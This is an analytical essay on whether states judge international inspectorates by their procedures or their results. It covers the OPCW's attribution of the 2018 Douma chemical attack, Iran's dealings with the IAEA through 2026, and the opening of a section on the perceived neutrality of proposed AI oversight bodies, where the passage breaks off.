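On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus. Eleven states, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, called a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. Britain proposed that the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that 82 states voted in favour and 24 against on 27 June. Another 26 abstained, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of that year's events.

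About 42 per cent of the organisation's members voted in favour, which was three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. World Politics Review's *Why Facts and Truth Have Become the Latest Battleground for U.N. Diplomacy* incorrectly describes this as three-quarters of the members. Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Pakistan all attended but voted neither for nor against.

Russia's delegate argued that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, so the members would have to amend the convention first (Kalamanov, 2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). He also claimed that attribution belonged to the Security Council, as part of its power to coerce states. Syria's ambassador called the decision politicised and aimed at one member (Al-Sabbagh, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*). The Russian Foreign Ministry (2018) alleged that Britain and its partners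 had bribed and blackmailed delegations.

India's objections carry more weight because India was not defending its own conduct. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Venu Rajamony* (2018), its ambassador said that perpetrators must answer for their acts and that India was open to discussing attribution within the convention. But he thought the decision would give the director general, as an individual, "unprecedented and unchecked powers" that a partisan head could misuse, and would make the investigator a judge as well. Like Russia, he considered it a disguised amendment to the convention.

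China voted against too. A year later, its ambassador complained in *Statement by Ambassador Xu Hong* (Xu, 2019) that attribution had caused "serious confrontation" and asked the Executive Council to supervise the investigators strictly. In its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020), China said that voting had replaced dialogue and that the OPCW risked becoming a political tool for some members to suppress others.

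The legal objection is weaker than it looks, because the convention's verification rules already required inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapon, and the 2018 decision used similar words. A single vote against an amendment to the convention also defeats it, so Syria could have blocked one alone. The new team could not make non-compliance findings, which only partly answers India's worry about the investigator acting as judge. Once the secretariat has announced that an air force gassed 43 people, few newspapers will wait for a committee of governments to confirm the finding before reporting it as fact.

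*The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (Clingendael Spectator, 2020) describes some states' more practical doubts. They disliked deciding such a question by vote, and feared that Syria would stop cooperating with the Fact-Finding Mission, which depended on an agreement with its government. They also noticed that the gravest cases would return to the Security Council, where Russia's vetoes had started the dispute.

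The other votes that day help to separate Russia's supporters from states with their own objections. Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each proposed an amendment to the British text, and none won more than 23 votes. Five of the 24 states that opposed the final text had supported none of these amendments: Botswana, India, Namibia, the Philippines and Uganda. India had voted against all five, so it was evidently not just following Russia, though it may have had reasons besides those it gave.

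### How investigators reached a conclusion on Douma

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. In its first two reports, it blamed the Syrian air force for attacks at Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in 2018. Its third report, published by the OPCW (2023), covers Douma and gives the fullest account of the team's reasoning.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which other international fact-finding bodies also use. According to Clingendael Spectator, it means the information would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. This is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

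The investigators started with four possibilities: someone had brought chemical weapons to the site and used them there, an aircraft had dropped them, someone had launched or spread them in another way, or no chemical attack had happened and someone had staged one afterwards. Syria and Russia favoured the last, accusing armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, of staging the scene with Western support.

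The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples. Its staff came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, and it consulted ten outside experts from three regions. Several of the experts had never worked on Douma before, and some worked separately on the same question. The team could not visit Douma because Syria refused access. Syria had told the OPCW in 2018 that it had stored the two gas cylinders from the scene securely, and in 2021 that they no longer existed. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, the team's head, Oñate (2023), said the team had drawn no inference from Syria's failure to cooperate.

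The investigators tested the main versions of the staging theory against physical evidence:

| Alternative explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Someone spread bleach or pesticide | Heavily chlorinated chemicals lay near the cylinder and weaker traces on the street, and wood at both sites had the same chemical fingerprint |
| Armed groups brought in bodies | The stiffness of the bodies suggested death within about 9 to 16 hours, and videos showed no wounds |
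| People carried the cylinders upstairs | Each assembly weighed almost 300 kg, the passages were narrow, and the damage fitted a fall from a considerable height |
| Someone dropped them from a neighbouring building | One site had no taller neighbour, and at the other a fall of about 15 metres would not explain the damage |

The chemical evidence is the strongest. To fake it, someone would have had to leave the right gradient of traces in two buildings under heavy shelling, without knowing where inspectors would take samples two weeks later. The scientific information needed to fake the traces in the wood was not yet available. The stiffness of the bodies is weaker evidence, because it rules out that the people had died days before, but not that they had died elsewhere that afternoon.

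The team then investigated who had dropped the cylinders. Witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight records showed five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23 and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The base is 32 km from Douma, just under eight minutes at the helicopter's top speed. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, one of which released the gas that killed 43 people.

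Russia flew the same type of helicopter as Syria there, and the two countries controlled the airspace over Douma. The investigators blamed the Syrian air force because they had no conclusive information that anyone else was flying those helicopters, sources told them that Syria had assigned seven to an elite unit at Dumayr, and they had already linked Syrian helicopters to similar cylinders elsewhere. Their inference is reasonable, but it is harder for outsiders to check than the chemistry. The OPCW blacked out some names and described several sources only as "reliable" or "credible". A government could ask another laboratory about the wood, but it would have to take the secretariat's word for these sources.

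### The dissenting inspectors

Two OPCW inspectors had disputed the earlier stage of the Douma investigation, in which the Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Ian Henderson, an engineer, concluded in an internal assessment that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The assessment leaked in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, complained in a June 2018 email that managers had rewritten the team's draft interim report so that it overstated the evidence for chlorine and left out doubts about the victims' symptoms. The email leaked in November 2019.

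The two men's complaints were harder to dismiss than Syria's because they came from inside the secretariat, from people with no apparent reason to protect the Syrian government. Bustani, the director general whom members had dismissed in 2002, publicly took their side. China asked the secretariat to respond to "divergent voices" among its staff and explain how the mission had reached its conclusions.

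Fernando Arias, the Spanish diplomat who succeeded Üzümcü, commissioned an inquiry, which found that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality. The OPCW published the results in February 2020. It said that Henderson had played only a supporting role and was not a member of the mission, and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before much of the analysis was done. Arias stood by the mission's conclusions.

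The inquiry examined who had disclosed documents and did not decide whether managers had distorted the draft. Henderson's formal status also has little bearing on whether his engineering was right. The OPCW could have asked outside engineers and toxicologists to hear both inspectors and publish their conclusions.

In 2023, investigators answered many of the outstanding technical questions. Their experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions ran drop tests. They found that the cylinder that landed on a bed had lost most of its speed when it broke through the roof, which would explain the slight damage to the room. Critics had also asked why so many people died before they could escape a gas they could smell. Two separate models indicated that the gas had spread through the building quickly and in very high concentrations. The investigators added that several victims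 had probably climbed from the basement towards the gas, because people in the area had learned to seek higher ground in a chemical attack.

According to the Bangkok Post, the team also dismissed the former inspectors' claims that the OPCW had altered the original findings. But Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, argues that the 2023 report has serious scientific flaws and calls it another attempt at a cover-up. Critics still dispute the symptoms, the cylinders' paths and the handling of the 2018 draft. The published evidence favours the investigators on the symptoms and the cylinders' paths. However, even a correct conclusion in 2023 can't show that managers treated their staff's doubts fairly in 2018.

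### Disinformation about inspectors

The dissent became public in the middle of a campaign against the investigators. Stewart describes how Syrian, Russian and Iranian officials and news outlets spread conflicting accounts of the attacks, including claims that child actors had posed as victims. She considers the campaign an almost complete success for Syria because it gave governments and the public an excuse to ignore the attacks. McLeish recounts that in April 2018, six days after the Douma attack, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to break into its networks.

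The campaign's effect is hard to judge. Stewart concedes that Russia's veto might have protected Syria anyway. She wrote early in 2021 that Syria had faced no consequences from the international community as a whole, but a few months later the OPCW's members suspended Syria's vote. The campaign may have affected public opinion more than it affected foreign ministries, which have their own specialists and can question the secretariat directly.

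Stewart recommends that inspectors explain their methods, admit possible biases and correct mistakes openly. This is good advice, but she includes an article about the leaked OPCW documents among her examples of the campaign. Syria's allies used those documents, but that doesn't make the inspectors' complaints disinformation. If a secretariat treats its own dissenters as part of a hostile campaign, an uninvolved government has more reason to wonder what else it has suppressed. The Douma team did better when it investigated the staging theory in detail instead of dismissing it because of who had proposed it.

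### What uninvolved states did

In July 2020, after the team's first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved in the attacks. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation, the first time it had done this to any member. Four votes show how opinion moved:

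| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Let the OPCW identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| November 2018 | Create a group to review how it would do so, as Russia and China wanted | 30 | 82 | 31 |
| November 2018 | Pass a budget that included money for attribution | 99 | 27 | 18 |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 34 |

Opposition fell from 24 votes to 15. It should have risen if the team's early reports had persuaded uninvolved states that it was partisan, because the later vote was on whether to punish Syria based on the team's findings. Support grew by only five, and abstentions rose from a fifth of the states voting to a quarter. Many governments were apparently unwilling either to defend Syria or to join its accusers. The comparison is rough because different states attended and the questions differed. Syria had also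 missed a deadline, so a government could vote to suspend it without believing every detail about the helicopters.

A UN vote in November 2018 helps to distinguish states that disliked attribution from states that distrusted the OPCW. A General Assembly committee usually agrees its yearly resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus. CBW Events reports that the committee had to vote that year, and the resolution passed by 148 to 7 with 23 abstentions. Of the 24 states that had opposed attribution in June, which included India and South Africa, only Cambodia, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria voted no.

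Attribution therefore seems to have ended the OPCW's habit of consensus and lost it the cooperation of the accused and a few of their allies. There is much less evidence that it lost the trust of uninvolved states. Russia refused to cooperate with the new attribution team or help pay for it. Attribution also made some of the inspectors' other work harder. From 2021 Syria denied a visa to an expert on a separate OPCW team that was checking Syria's original weapons declaration, and the dispute held up that team's work for long periods.

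Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, when Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the three Eastern European places. The vote is poor evidence of what members thought about Syria, since Russia had already lost its ICAO Council seat after invading Ukraine.

### A new government in Damascus

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Arias visited Damascus two months later, and in March 2025 the new foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, told the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of Assad's chemical weapons. OPCW staff began visiting sites that month, including some the old government had never declared. The OPCW thought more than 100 sites might need checking, so the work was bound to continue into 2026 and probably beyond.

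Syria went from obstruction to cooperation within a few months, although the OPCW had kept the same director general, rules and published findings. This fits the sceptical explanation, that states judge inspectors by their results, better than any explanation based on the organisation's design. If Assad's government ordered the attack on Douma, it knew that the investigators it accused of bias were right.

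However, the new leaders had fought Assad, so findings against him suited them. In a 2024 report, the team also blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack at Marea, but it has not yet had to investigate the new government's forces.

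## Whether states judge only the result: Iran, 2003 to 2026

In its strongest form, the sceptical explanation that fits Syria's sudden cooperation with the OPCW makes two claims. The first is that an accused government will attack whoever accuses it, because discrediting inspectors takes little effort and may save it from sanctions. The second is that other governments will side with their friends. If both are true, the organisation's design matters only as a source of arguments, since competent lawyers can find a fault in any procedure. Even a detailed and accurate complaint would be little evidence of why the government made it.

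The rival, procedural view is that governments also care how a body reaches its decisions. A government may tolerate a finding it dislikes if it had a proper hearing and saw others treated the same way.

The two views predict different behaviour from a state that deals with one inspectorate for many years. If the sceptics are right, the state will praise the inspectors when their reports help it and attack them when they don't, whether or not the procedure changes. If procedure matters, the state will sometimes accept an adverse finding, and it will cooperate less after unfair treatment even when the findings stay the same. Uninvolved governments should follow their alliances if the sceptics are right, but sometimes break with them over how the inspectors behaved if procedure matters.

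### What officials expect of fair procedures

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, tested part of this in an experiment with staff of 35 international organisations, including the IAEA. In 2021 each official read a short description of an imaginary organisation and judged how far its members would follow its rules. The researchers randomly varied four features of the organisation, including whether all members could take part in decisions (the fair version) or a few powerful states dominated (the unfair version). Because the features were assigned at random, they probably caused any consistent difference in the answers.

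The researchers scored the 978 answers from −2 ("not comply") to 2 ("fully comply"), with "don't know" as zero:

| Feature | Compared with | Average change | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | Naming and shaming | +0.170 | Yes |
| All members take part in decisions | A few powerful states dominate | +0.145 | Yes |
| Own sources, including inspections | States' reports on themselves | +0.076 | No |
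| Outside experts help the staff | Staff experts only | +0.060 | No |

The effect of fair participation is as large as if about 7 officials in 100 had changed their answer from "barely comply" to "comply", which are two points apart on this scale. When the researchers left out the "don't know" answers, the effect was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level in the simplest analysis, but it was once they allowed for the officials' age, gender and education.

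The study found an effect where a strict sceptic would have expected none, but the evidence has limits. The officials were predicting what governments would do, and people who work for international organisations may like to think that fairness works. Only 8.4 per cent of those invited took part. The question was about obeying rules, not trusting inspectors, and "fair" meant a share in decisions, which is closer to shared control than to equal treatment. The work is also an unfinished draft. The German sociologist Renate Mayntz, whom Tokhi and colleagues quote, argued in 2010 that the importance of legitimacy is easy to overestimate, and an effect of this size does not refute her.

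The draft also summarises psychological research on why procedures matter. One reason is that people who can't tell whether a decision is right judge it by whether the procedure was fair. An accused government usually knows whether it hid uranium, so it has little need to rely on the procedure, but other governments don't know. If states judge decisions the same way people do, a fair procedure should persuade those other governments more than it persuades the accused one.

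### Undeclared sites and the first referral, 2002–06

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003. Over the next months his inspectors established that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium. In November 2003 he reported that Iran had concealed such work for 18 years, but that he had so far found no evidence linking it to a weapons programme. John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, called the conclusion about weapons impossible to believe.

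Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad, the same explanation Veland's engineers gave for their pumps. Pakistan, where the equipment came from, supplied parts for comparison, and in 2005 the agency's secretariat concluded that the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation. This gave Iran some reason to trust the laboratories.

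Iran had less reason to trust the Board. Its member governments knew about Iran's breaches by November 2003 but did not call them non-compliance until September 2005, after Iran had resumed nuclear work that it had suspended under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany. In between, South Korea admitted to secret experiments, including one in which scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but took no further action. South Korea's quantities were far smaller and it cooperated quickly, but an Iranian official could still conclude that the Board had treated an American ally more gently.

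The Board's later votes on Iran show how support changed:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005, finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006, report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| June 2022, demand for answers about uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | Against |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
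| June 2026, demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Russia and China helped send Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and opposed doing so 20 years later. The Board's composition and voting rules had not changed, and by 2026 Iran was giving inspectors much less access than in 2006. Russia's and China's relations with the United States had deteriorated badly. The sceptics' second claim fits these two governments' votes well.

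Iran responded to the 2006 referral by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### Documents that Iran could not examine

In 2004 American intelligence obtained documents that seemed to describe Iranian work on high explosives and a missile warhead, and in 2005 it showed them to the IAEA. Iran called them forgeries. The governments that supplied the material let the agency show Iran some of it, but often refused to let the agency hand over copies. ElBaradei repeatedly asked them to allow this. Iran therefore had to answer accusations based partly on papers that its experts could not test.

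Secrecy protected the people who had supplied the documents. Iran's request for the originals doesn't show that it was innocent, because a guilty government would also have wanted them, to find out who had betrayed it. In November 2011 Amano published the agency's analysis and judged the information credible overall, because it was broadly consistent and came from more than ten governments as well as the agency's own work. Consistency makes forgery less likely if the sources are independent, but outsiders couldn't check whether they were.

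Iran also accused the agency of leaking Iranian secrets. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials alleged that the killers had learned their names through the IAEA. In September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi, who ran Iran's nuclear organisation and had survived one of the attacks, told the General Conference that saboteurs had cut the power lines to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. He said inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit there the next morning, and suggested that terrorists had infiltrated the agency.

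Nobody has publicly proved that the agency passed on the names. The visit to Fordow is weak evidence, because inspectors went there often, so one visit or another was likely to follow any incident. But American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover in Iraq, and Iranian officials would have been careless to rule out something similar.

### A favourable result and its end, 2015–24

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock of it and apply the Additional Protocol again, and the powers agreed to lift the nuclear sanctions in return. First the agency had to settle the questions about past weapons work. In December it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

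This contradicted years of Iranian denials. Iran rejected the conclusion but did not reduce its cooperation, and the Board closed the matter by consensus. The following month, inspectors gained access to more of Iran's nuclear industry than before. Iran's response fits the view that states react to a finding's consequences better than the view that they react to the finding itself, because this finding came with the end of sanctions.

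From 2016 Amano reported every quarter that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iranian ministers, who had accused him of working for Washington, now cited his reports as proof of their good faith. He still led the same secretariat, and the leaked cables about his sympathies were still online. But the procedure had changed as well as the result. Iran had negotiated the new inspection rules itself and had a vote on the commission that handled disputes, so the procedural view may explain part of the ministers' change in attitude.

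The United States left the deal in May 2018, while the inspectors were still confirming that Iran was honouring it. Iran kept its uranium stock within the deal's limit for another year, hoping that European trade would make up for American sanctions, and then began to exceed the limit. Cooperating with the inspectors had become less useful to Iran, whatever it thought of them, because their favourable reports had not protected it from sanctions.

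A new dispute began after Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018 and Israel later shared material from it with the agency. In 2019 inspectors sampled a site at Turquzabad that Israel had publicly named, and found uranium particles. Iran delayed visits to two more sites for months, objecting to questions based on alleged intelligence from an enemy. Inspectors found particles there too. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium. The agency asked where the material had come from and where it was now. According to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, Iran has given no "technically credible answers" since 2019.

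The agency's own samples made the origin of the tip less important, as they had in North Korea. Iran could fairly ask why Israel, which stays outside the NPT, should be able to choose where its rival is inspected, but that complaint does not explain the uranium in the samples.

Iran reduced inspections in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under a law its parliament passed after the assassination of the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In June 2022 it removed cameras in response to the Board's vote, and in September 2023 it barred several of the most experienced inspectors. Iran took these steps after sanctions, the assassination and criticism from the Board, while the inspectors' methods had hardly changed.

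### From the June 2025 vote to the war of 2026

The Iranian news site Tabnak has published a partly condensed Persian text of the report that Grossi sent to the Board and the Security Council on 13 November 2026. It gives most of the agency's account of events. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing nuclear and other sites in Iran the next day. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The agency halted its verification when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety.

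On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi answered that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. He nevertheless negotiated a compromise with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and they signed it in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for notifications and inspections at all of Iran's declared facilities, including the damaged ones. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn but not to the bombed ones.

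The Cairo agreement comes closest in this period to a test of procedure, since it changed the arrangements for inspection but not the inspectors or the unanswered questions. Iran cooperated somewhat more, but it was also trying to avoid the return of UN sanctions, which came back later that September anyway. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran before each of its regular meetings, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day. Better procedure may have gained the inspectors some access, but it did not keep Iran in the agreement after an unwelcome vote.

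In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection legally unenforceable and practically impossible. Later that month satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The agency asked to see the material, and Iran refused.

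Grossi, by then a candidate for UN secretary-general, attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva that February to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency stopped its verification a second time. Satellite images from March and April showed that the attacks had hit several nuclear sites, and a strike on 29 March badly damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab.

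On 10 June the Board demanded access to Iran's facilities and information about its uranium. *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, an article in the state-linked Tehran Times, reports that Iran, China and Russia called Grossi's recent reports political. Araghchi asked the foreign ministers of Board members not to let the agency become an American instrument.

A week later, Donald Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which Iran would, as part of a final agreement, deal with its enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside the country under the agency's supervision. Iran was ready to let the agency oversee its most sensitive material, though it had just called the agency politicised. Iran may have had no better candidate, since any other inspectorate would have needed years to build the same expertise. Still, its willingness suggests that distrust of the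 agency was not the main obstacle. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran announced countermeasures. The agency kept notifying Iran of planned inspections at a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, but did not get in.

### The referral and the November Board meeting

The Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association, China, Russia and Iran said the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Their legal objection is weak, given the Board's duty to report non-compliance. Their concern about politicisation was stronger, since the Board had waited 15 months to report Iran and its members knew that Russia and China could veto any Security Council action.

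The votes of June and September 2026 help show how uninvolved states viewed the agency, because the same 35 governments sat on the Board for both. Russia, China and Niger voted no both times, and one member could not vote because it owed dues. Support rose from 21 to 23 and abstentions fell from ten to eight, although the September measure was more severe. If the bombing had convinced the abstainers that the agency was a tool of Iran's enemies, they should have moved toward voting no. Two votes are limited evidence, however, and the governments may have been reacting to Iran's continued refusals, the failed memorandum or American pressure.

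On 1 October Iran sent the agency a note explaining its objections. Grossi replied that the recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and Iran had not explained, and that they did not reopen the questions in his predecessor's 2015 report. His reply is mostly convincing, because the Board could close an inquiry on the evidence it had in 2015 without promising to ignore uranium that inspectors found later.

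On 27 October, Grossi told the Security Council that 440 kg of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, but that remote monitoring had shown no attempt to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). He proposed returning to the Cairo agreement. Iran's ambassador complained that the Council was silent about the attacks on his country (Deutschlandfunk, *IAEA-Chef Grossi fordert von Iran Kooperation mit seiner Behörde*, 2026).

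In his report of 13 November, Grossi added that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant just before the June 2025 attacks and agreed to a visit. The bombing prevented that visit, so the first missed inspection was not Iran's fault, but Iran has chosen to reject every request since.

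Two days after the report, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on television that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, where Iran was also helping the agency install equipment to monitor spent fuel.

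### Iran's case and the replies to it

At the November Board meeting, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, objected to "being bombed on the one hand" while having to hand over detailed information on the other. *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, from the semi-official Mehr News, gives his argument as Iran wished to present it. He argued that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium because the United States and Israel attacked facilities under its safeguards, and that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, he said, the Board and the General Conference passed nearly ten resolutions. He said the recent attacks were larger and hit operating plants with nuclear material inside, but the IAEA had met them with "deadly silence".

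Najafi uses the comparison with Iraq to claim unequal treatment, and the resolutions of the 1980s do exist. The charge of silence is unfair to Grossi, who told the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities breaches the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Tabnak's text includes his statement, which an Iranian outlet had no reason to invent. But he spoke in general terms, and a director general cannot pass a resolution. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft against such attacks from the General Conference. Western diplomats told AP that the United States had lobbied against the draft and raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding, as it had done over Israel in 1982. The lack of a condemnation is therefore better evidence about the agency's members than about its inspectors.

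Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. In a statement before the November meeting, it said that the United States, as a member of the Board, would learn information from inspections, and that Iran had no solid guarantee this information "would not be used for further attacks". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that Iran pointed to an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme.

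This complaint is stronger than it may sound. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on the amount, form and location of Iran's enriched uranium. The United States would receive those reports, and such reports do not stay confidential for long. Reuters saw the one of 13 November on the day it came out. But the United States had already found and bombed the main sites, and Iran's opponents can watch the Isfahan tunnels from space as well as the agency can. They may not know whether the uranium is still inside, and inspectors would have to find that out.

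Iran's other argument is about timing. Araghchi pointed out that the first attack came less than 24 hours after the Board's June 2025 resolution, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for an attack. The resolution may have helped Israel justify the attack, but it did not cause it, because a campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Before the referral in September 2026, Iran warned Western countries against turning the agency into an instrument of war, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua. A government in Iran's position could reasonably expect the next adverse vote to be dangerous even if every inspector was honest.

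The agency has acknowledged part of Iran's case. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* carries English excerpts from the November report, which describes the situation after the attacks as "unprecedented" and suggests that Iran readmit inspectors gradually. Grossi said he was prepared to consider Iran's legitimate worries about safety and security, but he did not accept that they cancelled its obligations. The NPT allows a member to leave after three months' notice, but a member that stays in, as Iran has, must still accept inspections.

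Britain, France, Germany and the United States were less sympathetic. In June 2026 they told the Board that Iran's conduct threatened "the very integrity of the global nuclear safeguards regime", according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. In November they accused Iran of stonewalling and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels may not keep inspectors out, but that argument doesn't address Iran's fear of another attack, and the United States had carried out the last two.

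### Which complaints an inspectorate could meet

Iran's complaints have different targets, and a change in the agency would help with only some of them:

| Complaint | What it concerns | What an inspectorate could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations rested on documents Iran could not examine | Design | Rely only on documents that it may show to the accused, or confirm them with its own samples |
| Board members could learn where the uranium is | Design | Report amounts to the Board and keep locations within the secretariat |
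| The Board was gentler with South Korea | Design | Set criteria and deadlines for non-compliance in advance |
| The questions were closed in 2015, and saboteurs may have planted the uranium | Findings | Publish its reasoning and let other laboratories repeat the analysis |
| The agency did not condemn the attacks | Attacks, and members' reaction to them | Speak out, though only member states can pass a resolution |
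| Further attacks may follow an inspection | Attacks | Very little |

The second remedy would probably be the most useful to Iran now. Inspectors could weigh the uranium, seal the containers and tell the Board only whether the full amount was there. Other governments would have to trust the secretariat more, because they could no longer check the details themselves, and Iran's opponents might refuse. The location would also be hard to keep secret, because a satellite can follow inspectors to a tunnel even if their report doesn't say where they went.

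None of these changes would have been enough on its own. In September 2026 Najafi said Iran would cooperate only as far as circumstances and its security allowed, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. Two weeks later Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Grossi complained that Iran was refusing to talk to the agency until it had a wider political settlement. Iran was using access as something to trade, which fits the sceptical view better than it fits a dispute about procedure.

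The sceptical view explains Iran's conduct better than the procedural one. Iran cooperated most when cooperation brought the end of sanctions and least after attacks and threats, and this pattern held under three directors general with much the same staff. Iran's complaints may still have been more than excuses. Iran tolerated the adverse finding of 2015, and its fear about disclosing the uranium's location is about who receives reports. The Board could change that rule without changing any finding.

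## Who would see the proposed AI oversight bodies as neutral

In November 2026 Iran complained that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's Board, would learn what the inspectors found. Under the plans that the heads of leading AI companies favour, the United States would have a much larger role in an AI oversight body, which it would found and lead. No such body has inspected anyone yet, so governments can judge only its design and its sponsors' past conduct.

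AI inspections would also fall on different states than nuclear inspections do. The IAEA has plenty to inspect even though the NPT exempts the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. An AI body that exempted the United States and China would have very little to inspect, because the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, come mainly from those two countries.

### Access that Washington can withdraw

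In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two models from the American company Anthropic under export controls, days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got one of them, Claude Fable 5, to find flaws in a program and in one case to write code that exploited them, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. Anthropic disputed the danger but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let about a hundred institutions, all American, use Anthropic's most capable model, according to Accascina, a former UN development official.

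The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* reports that the shutdown surprised other countries that rely on American models, and that the EU held talks with Washington about access. No inspection body had been involved, so European governments could not complain of a biased inspection. American officials had used a law written for physical goods, and Anthropic said there were no rules for negotiating its way out.

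Foreign evaluators also depend on the US government for access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements with American companies to test their models before release, but the US government blocked this early access until October 2026. If it can shut out testers from a close ally, it can also shut out testers from the United Nations.

An evaluator that may lose access again also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the American government. The British testers may well resist that pressure, but Chinese officials have no way to tell whether they do.

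### Plans for a body led by the United States

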